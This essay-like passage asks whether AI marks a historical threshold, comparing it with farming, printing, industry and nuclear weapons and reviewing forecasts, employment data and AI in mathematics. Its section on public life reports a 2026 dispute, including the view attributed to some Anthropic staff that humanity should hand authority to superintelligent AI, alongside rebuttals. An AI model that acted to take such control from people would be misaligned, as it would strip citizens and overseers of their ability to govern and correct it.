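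## How AI compares with earlier turning points in history

Both sides also appeal to history. People who expect a threshold cite farming and industry as evidence that some changes permanently alter human life. People who expect continuity reply that others have often predicted the end of the old world and have so far been wrong. Neither point is much use for judging AI until one looks at how the earlier changes happened.

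### Farming, printing, industry and the bomb

People in western Asia began to farm about 11,500 years ago. Farming led to permanent villages and later to landlords, kings and taxes. The world's population grew from perhaps 5 million to between 150 and 300 million by the time of Christ. The skeletons of early farmers are often shorter and show more disease than those of the hunters before them, so farming wasn't plainly an improvement for the people who took it up. But their descendants couldn't return to hunting and gathering, which could have fed only a small fraction of them. Even a catastrophe might not have undone the change for long. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that people in several parts of the world invented farming independently within a fairly short time, and thinks survivors would very probably rebuild civilisation.

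Printing spread much faster. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 presses in more than 200 European towns had produced over ten million books. Printing affected religion, science, law and trade, and without it Martin Luther's quarrel with the Pope might have stayed local. Yet most Europeans in 1600 still lived much as their great-grandparents had. Other societies also show that printing was optional. The Chinese had printed from carved wooden blocks for centuries without a Reformation, and the Ottoman Turks had no press for books in their own language until the 1720s. Printing is a good model for the continuity view, since it was very important but probably not a threshold.

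Industrialisation began in Britain around 1760 and took about a century to transform the country. Since the early nineteenth century, income per person worldwide has risen more than tenfold, and life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. Most people used to work the land, whereas about a quarter of the world's workers do now. These changes altered the basic conditions of life, because people now expect to live much longer and depend on far more manufactured goods. They also can't go back, because artificial fertiliser, which German chemists first made on an industrial scale in 1913, now helps to grow the food of roughly half the people alive.

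The first nuclear test took place in July 1945, and by the mid-1980s there were about 70,000 warheads. Governments have since scrapped most of them, leaving about 12,000, and South Africa gave up its entire arsenal of six bombs, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, cites Toby Ord's claim that with nuclear weapons, human-made risks to humanity's survival first exceeded natural ones, such as asteroids.

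| | Breadth | Depth | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Nearly all of life | Great | Thousands of years | None once populations had grown |
| Printing | Wide | Moderate | About 50 years across Europe | Possible at a cost |
| Industrialisation | Nearly all of life | Great | About a century in Britain | None without mass hunger |
| Nuclear weapons | Narrow | Disputed | A few years | Weapons yes, knowledge no |
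| AI in December 2026 | Wide, mostly in desk work | Slight so far | A few years | Considerable so far |

AI scores lowest on depth. People still fall ill, grow old and die as they did in 2021, and they still run their own governments. Ending the need for human labour or losing human control would be a deep change, but both are forecasts. AI's effects are also fairly reversible for now. If every AI company closed tomorrow, many offices would be in chaos, but nobody would starve, and most staff would remember how they worked in 2022. Reversal will get harder each year, and nobody can take back the models that developers have already released for download.

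So far, AI resembles printing more than farming, but a fair observer might have said the same of steam power in 1776. That year, James Watt's first commercial engines started work and Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*, in which he mentions steam engines only in passing and doesn't foresee an industrial revolution. AI's resemblance to printing this early is therefore only weak evidence against its being a threshold, and assessing whether it is one requires forecasts.

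### Transformationalists and skeptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasts about AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human intelligence and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. The paper does not address whether the transformation would be good or bad.

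Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued this in 1993, partly because he thought people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think the change is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics forecast just as far ahead but expect progress to level off. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

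Fisher and Severini identify three questions that divide the camps, and think science can't settle any of them. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether people could recognise it if it did. This matters less than they suggest, because a machine that does a chemist's work will have the same effect on chemistry whether or not it counts as intelligent. The second is how much of history to consider. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known strong transformationalist, starts his trend at the Big Bang, while most economists look at a few decades. The third is whether technical progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

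Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. They add that the belief can be partly self-fulfilling, since governments and companies that think transformative AI is inevitable will race to build it. The second point is a good one, but the first applies mainly to people who make claims about the whole of history. Someone who expects AI to outdo human researchers by 2030 doesn't need a theory of all history, but does need recent trends to last about four more years.

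### Forecasts from Adams, Kurzweil and Modis

The longer forecasts have a poor record. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and believed that human thought was accelerating according to a law. In an essay dated 1909, which later appeared in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases and supposed, by analogy with electricity, that each phase lasts the square root of the one before. His mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last about 17½ years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more. Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

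Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years, which would move the limit to about 2025. AI was advancing quickly in that year, but Adams deserves little credit for the match, because he got the date by taking square roots of a number he had chosen himself, and it was his second choice. He also thought the limit might be an indefinitely long standstill, so almost any later history would have fitted his theory.

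In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next. He also argued that when one method runs out, another takes over, and he expected the shrinking of transistors to run out by 2019. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate, and a "singularity", a change so fast that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

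Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the next century's worth of progress, at the rate of that time, would take only 25 years, until about 2026. By his estimate, the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the same rate. The years since 2001 should therefore have brought about four times as much progress as the century that produced antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power and the computer. That may be arguable for computing, but it is hard to believe of medicine, transport or housing. Kurzweil repeated the forecast in *Reinventing humanity*, where he expected "20 years" of progress by 2014 and as much again in the following seven. These forecasts can't be checked because nobody has a unit for measuring progress. He did better with a more definite forecast, that machines would match human intelligence in 2029, which no longer looks as wild as it did to most researchers twenty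 years ago.

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has the wrong curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster and faster at first, then more slowly as they run short of grass. The simplest formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where X is the quantity at time t, M is its ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this curve is almost identical to an exponential. Modis pointed out that if the exponential were right, the single year 2025 would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century. It plainly did not.

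But Modis's own forecasts of internet use set the ceilings too low. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) reported that 68 per cent of Americans, 45 per cent of Europeans and 8 per cent of everyone else used the internet in 2005. Modis declared the boom years over and expected American use to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that it is now around 92 per cent, though they add that he had offered the 72 per cent figure as notional. In 2012 he still expected use outside America and the European Union to stall at 33 per cent and grow again only after a lull, but the lull never came. ITU's *year in review 2025* (2025), a survey by the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that 6 billion people were online in 2025, about three-quarters of the world's population.

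Another of his examples was American oil, whose total output had followed an S-curve closely for about 150 years and seemed to be nearing its ceiling. Then drillers learned to get oil out of shale, and annual production rose to a record. Fitting a ceiling to past data means assuming that nobody will find a new method, but technology forecasters need to predict whether someone will.

Modis calculated that an S-curve doesn't depart clearly from an exponential until it has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. So if a trend shows no sign of bending, its ceiling is probably at least seven times its present level. METR's measure of the length of task AI can do is now up to 27 hours, so by this rule its ceiling would be 200 hours or more, which is five working weeks. The warning that every curve bends is correct, but a great deal could change before this one does.

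### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Fisher and Severini offer a simple model of why progress would speed up or slow down, which extrapolating a curve doesn't explain. In their model, innovations drive progress and bottlenecks hold it back, as a weak battery holds back every electric aircraft. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, it continues steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is Kurzweil's singularity.

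The best evidence on this favours the bottleneck argument. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown by a factor of 23, while the growth in economic efficiency that it produces has fallen by nearly half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. Research productivity has also fallen in nearly every field the paper covers, from soybeans and wheat to new drugs.

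Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by counting an idea as something that raises output by a given percentage, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. By this definition, a researcher who adds as many bushels to the harvest as her predecessor did is less productive, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest. By two measures, cancer research grew more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, so research in a new field may get easier before it gets harder.

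AI could raise productivity growth by adding researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. In the model that Bloom and colleagues think fits their evidence, long-run productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by a number that measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. That number is about 3.4 for the American economy, where research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, giving productivity growth of about 1.3 per cent. To sustain 10 per cent, research effort would have to grow by 34 per cent a year. No country can train scientists at that rate, but companies have been adding computing power for AI much faster.

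Much depends on whether computing power can replace a whole researcher. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's research now moves twice as fast. A single doubling across all research would offset about 13 years of declining research productivity, but the speed would have to keep doubling to bring about the third of Fisher and Severini's futures. In mathematics, which has few bottlenecks, AI helped to settle more of the best-known open problems in six months of 2026 than people had in the previous three decades. Researchers in other fields may have to wait for a crop to ripen or a patient to recover. The falling productivity of research is therefore a strong reason to doubt that progress will speed up by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will speed it up.

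### The hinge of history

Another argument for doubt does not depend on facts about technology. In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", meaning a uniquely dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill replies that this is very unlikely before considering any evidence, because if humanity has a long future, there will be an enormous number of other times, and only one can be the most influential. He measures a time's influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given sum then rather than investing it for later.

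Suppose that human history lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Without other evidence, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. New evidence multiplies these odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true raises the chance to only about 1 in 100. Raising it to 1 in 2 takes evidence that is about 10,000 times more likely.

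MacAskill thinks informal arguments about superintelligence provide far too little evidence to show that the present is the most influential time ever. He imagines a future far longer than a million years, which makes any one period very unlikely to be the most influential, so the claim needs very strong evidence. He notes that a medical trial that just passes the usual test of significance multiplies the odds by about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive.

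People rightly believe very improbable things when they see them, such as the particular order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸. MacAskill argues that the claim that we live at the most important moment in history is more like seeing the cards come out in perfect order, which suggests that nobody shuffled the pack. People who reach that conclusion about their own time should likewise suspect their reasoning, since everyone sees the events of their own day most vividly. He cites Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." Li Si's claim had some merit. Although the Qin dynasty collapsed within about 15 years of uniting China, the idea of a single Chinese state has lasted for more than two thousand years.

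Mogensen objects to the way MacAskill sets up the odds. Parfit thought the present decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future. Suppose there is one chance in ten that this century is the last, and nine in ten that 10,000 more will follow. If this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential of those that remain, so the starting probability that it is the most influential is at least one in ten. That probability looks far smaller if we consider only the average number of centuries to come, which is about 9,000. Mogensen's reasoning is correct, but it depends on the one-in-ten figure, and people get such figures from the same arguments about AI and engineered diseases that MacAskill finds too weak.

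Influence may also be concentrated early in history. A civilisation on one planet is small enough for one group to affect all of it, and once a permanent mistake has been made, later people cannot prevent it. Ord has therefore proposed giving earlier people a higher starting probability of being the most influential. MacAskill thinks his formula does not work, partly because it would have implied that the most influential people had very probably lived already, but he accepts that the present is unusual. If the economy grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be brief, and a brief period full of new inventions is a likely time for a decisive one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential century is one of the next hundred, and each of those is equally likely,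 the chance for this one rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

MacAskill also argues that later people will spend money better because they will know more, just as people today know more than a European of 1600 who believed in werewolves. He concludes that altruists should generally invest now and let later generations do the spending. That is a reasonable argument about charity, but AI could be a threshold without being the most important thing that ever happens. Farming and industrialisation both altered the basic conditions of life, though at most one of them can have been the most influential change in history. His argument counts mainly against the boldest forecasts, such as Bostrom's suggestion that the first superintelligence might determine the whole future.

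Counting past thresholds gives a starting probability for the more modest claim. If farming and industrialisation are the only clear thresholds of the last 120 centuries, the rate is one in 60 centuries, and including nuclear weapons makes it one in 40. Two or three cases are a poor sample, but they suggest that we would reach even odds with evidence that is 40 to 60 times likelier if this century contains a threshold than if it doesn't. AI's use in improving AI is evidence for a threshold, since electric motors weren't used to design better motors. This evidence probably isn't 50 times likelier if there is a threshold, because AI could speed up research and still take decades to change how most people live. If it is ten times likelier, the chance that this century contains a threshold rises from one in 60 to about one in seven.

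## What AI is changing in labour, work and public life

If AI is a threshold, some of the change may already show in people's daily activities. Arendt's three activities are a useful test because she tied each to a basic condition: labour to life itself, work to people's dependence on a made world, and action to life among others. For each activity, the evidence could show that people are doing more or less of the same thing, that the condition itself has changed, or that neither has happened yet.

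### Labour

Employment figures imperfectly measure labour in Arendt's sense. They omit someone who cooks supper at home, which is labour, and include a salaried cabinetmaker, who is doing what she called work. But she thought modern people treat almost everything they do as a way of making a living, and the figures show whether people can still earn a living.

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records for millions of American workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use these records and rank occupations by exposure, roughly how much of the job AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed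 occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is the cause, firms may later run short of experienced workers, because they get them by hiring inexperienced ones.

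It is less certain that AI is the cause. The gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the three economists exclude technology firms and computer jobs. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the payroll records than in national surveys. Their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, therefore presents the findings as early signs, not as estimates of AI's effect. The overall effect is also small. Nela Richardson of ADP Research, part of the company that supplies the records, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to June, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6 per cent.

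Other American studies disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in the summer of 2026 because they thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, which found that employment rose up to 2024 in the sectors most exposed to AI.

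Unemployment can stay steady despite a gap in occupations exposed to AI. A graduate who can't find work as a junior copywriter may take a hotel job instead, which is a loss to her but doesn't add to unemployment.

The French evidence is mixed. In *Generative AI*, a study for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Part of the fall in hiring may come from people keeping their jobs, which leaves firms with fewer posts to fill.

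Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links the French figures to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign of a link with remote work. This pattern could arise without AI, because employers may find juniors hard to train remotely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the declines in the American figures are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to assist workers, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced staff. Remote work alone would not explain this difference. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Tucker in which early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and some of that decline may have begun earlier. Few firms could have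 reorganised around a chatbot so quickly, so something else probably contributed too.

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would not settle how much it has changed employment. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or may avoid mentioning AI to prevent controversy. The count would also leave out people whom firms never hired, who account for most of the change that the Stanford economists find.

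All this is a change of degree at most. A 23-year-old who wants office work probably has a harder start than one did in 2022, and AI is probably part of the reason, but nearly everyone still has to earn a living. The labour Arendt mainly had in mind, such as cleaning, cooking and looking after small children, has hardly changed. She expected automation to empty the factories, but AI has affected office workers first.

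### Work

Mathematicians may be the desk workers most exposed to AI. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) puts them at the top of its list, above court reporters and proofreaders. Mathematicians are also a good example of Arendt's idea of work, because what they make lasts. People still use Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, more than two thousand years after he wrote it down.

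AI systems proved many theorems in 2026, including some famous ones. This could hurt young mathematicians in two different ways. Universities may hire fewer of them, which would put them in much the same position as young people looking for office jobs. They may also lose interest in proving theorems because machines do it better, which would change the activity itself for them.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, ask what would be left for people to do. Tanya Klowden studies art, and Terence Tao is one of the best-known living mathematicians. Writing in March, they thought deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI working alone. That judgement was out of date within months, but most of their argument doesn't depend on it.

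Klowden and Tao's main claim is that AI separates a finished product from the thinking that used to go into it. Printing changed how ideas spread, but people still had to come up with them. Similarly, mathematicians could rarely produce a good proof without understanding why it worked, and experienced readers learned to judge proofs by what Klowden and Tao call their smell. A proof that smells right shows where the difficulty lies, which step overcomes it and which parts are routine. Readers can then try the idea on other problems and often repair small mistakes. An AI trained only to be correct may produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give the reader little insight.

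A program such as Lean can check each step of a proof, but not whether the proof answers the intended question. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that if *n* is greater than 2, no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The natural numbers are understood here to start at 1. An AI that started them at 0 could refute the theorem in one line, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the program would certify the refutation. A person who knows what Fermat meant would see the mistake immediately.

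Some expect mathematicians to spend more time on questions that programs cannot easily score, such as which problems deserve attention, why an approach looked promising and how far a method might extend. AI is hard to train on these questions, partly because mathematicians publish their successes and seldom describe their false starts. The profession has adapted before. Many mathematicians distrusted the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which was too long to check fully by hand, but they gradually agreed on standards for such proofs, including sharing the code so that others could run it.

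How long people will keep the role of explaining proofs is uncertain. Mathematicians who read OpenAI's October results found new ideas in them, so at least some AI proofs offer insight. An AI that explained its proofs well would also take over some of the explaining. Klowden and Tao anticipate this and wonder whether people would then redefine understanding again.

Even if AI's proofs are good, they may not add much to what Arendt called the world. She compared the world to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it, and a theorem that nobody reads does neither. Klowden and Tao fear a flood of papers that are correct and new but don't build anyone's intuition. Tao has already met a related problem in an effort he helped start, which used AI tools to search the literature on open problems and posted the findings on a website. The tools then relied on the website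 as an authority, which got in the way of finding anything new.

AI has changed mathematics in kind. Until recently, people found every important proof, sometimes with a computer's help, but AI can now find some without them. If that lasts, mathematicians will depend on a body of knowledge that people only partly made and may only partly understand, which would change the condition of their work. Klowden and Tao partly support both sides of the threshold debate. They call AI "a natural evolution of human tools", but they also say that separating a product from the thought behind it is unprecedented, and they see no practical way to undo AI's spread.

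The evidence doesn't yet show that AI has fundamentally changed work in general. Mathematics is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check the result and nobody has to handle any materials. Programming is the closest parallel. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September. But builders, potters and surgeons still do their manual work largely as they did in 2022.

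### Action

Arendt complained that the voting booth is too small because it has room for only one person. A conversation with a chatbot usually involves only one person too, and an American who asked one about the November 2026 midterm elections got an answer that nobody else saw.

A mistake about a deadline can prevent someone from voting. Newspapers also make such mistakes, but all their readers see the same page, and one of them is likely to complain. A chatbot answers each person separately, so its mistakes are harder for others to notice. Still, this is at most a change of degree, because people have always depended on others, such as party workers, broadcasters and relatives, to tell them about candidates.

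Action would change far more if people stopped deciding public matters for themselves. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever do so. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. People who hold this view argue that once driverless cars are shown to be safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, they argue, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational, or even unethical.

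Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources. But he also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

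Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will. In Newsweek, Castro (2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) explains that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said greater efficiency would not justify either. He distinguishes governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks automating such tasks is often desirable, but that some uses may need limits, especially AI that builds the next AI without enough supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

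His rivals had already spoken in favour of human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk, by contrast, repeated his forecast that people will become like pet Labradors, though he also supports technology to connect brains to computers so that people could keep an advantage.

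Musk's remark is a forecast, while Wang's is a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting people to give up control is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but that only some of those who expect this think it would be good. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, predicts a similar outcome and treats it as a disaster. Ball evidently thinks people still have choices to make, since he writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that his team exists to ask how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency.

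The chief executives largely agree on the role people should have. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against rivals' slogans. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that these rivals talk about human agency "without actually doing anything different in their products". The complaint has some force, since all these companies are automating increasingly complex work. They also all had reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and politicians were using the issue against the industry. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity,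 "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear when an AI drives a car or sets taxes, but much of what a state does lies in between. An AI that handles one claim for disability benefit from start to finish completes a task. If it handles every claim, it largely decides how the country treats disabled people, even though no law gave it that power. Arendt described bureaucracy as rule by nobody, and thought it could be among the cruellest forms of rule because nobody has to answer for what happens. Legislators could prevent this by giving each claimant the right to a hearing before an official who can overrule the machine, provided the official has time to listen.

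The comparison with driverless cars is also limited. Accident statistics can settle who should drive because everyone in a car wants to arrive alive, but the people of a country want different things, and no statistics can settle what they should do together.

People could also lose much of their influence over public life without handing any decisions to AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters could still remove a government, but they would have little idea what to ask of the next one.

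None of this has happened yet, so the evidence on action shows no change of condition. Any change in how people learn about politics is one of degree. People still elect their lawmakers and can still refuse a handover.
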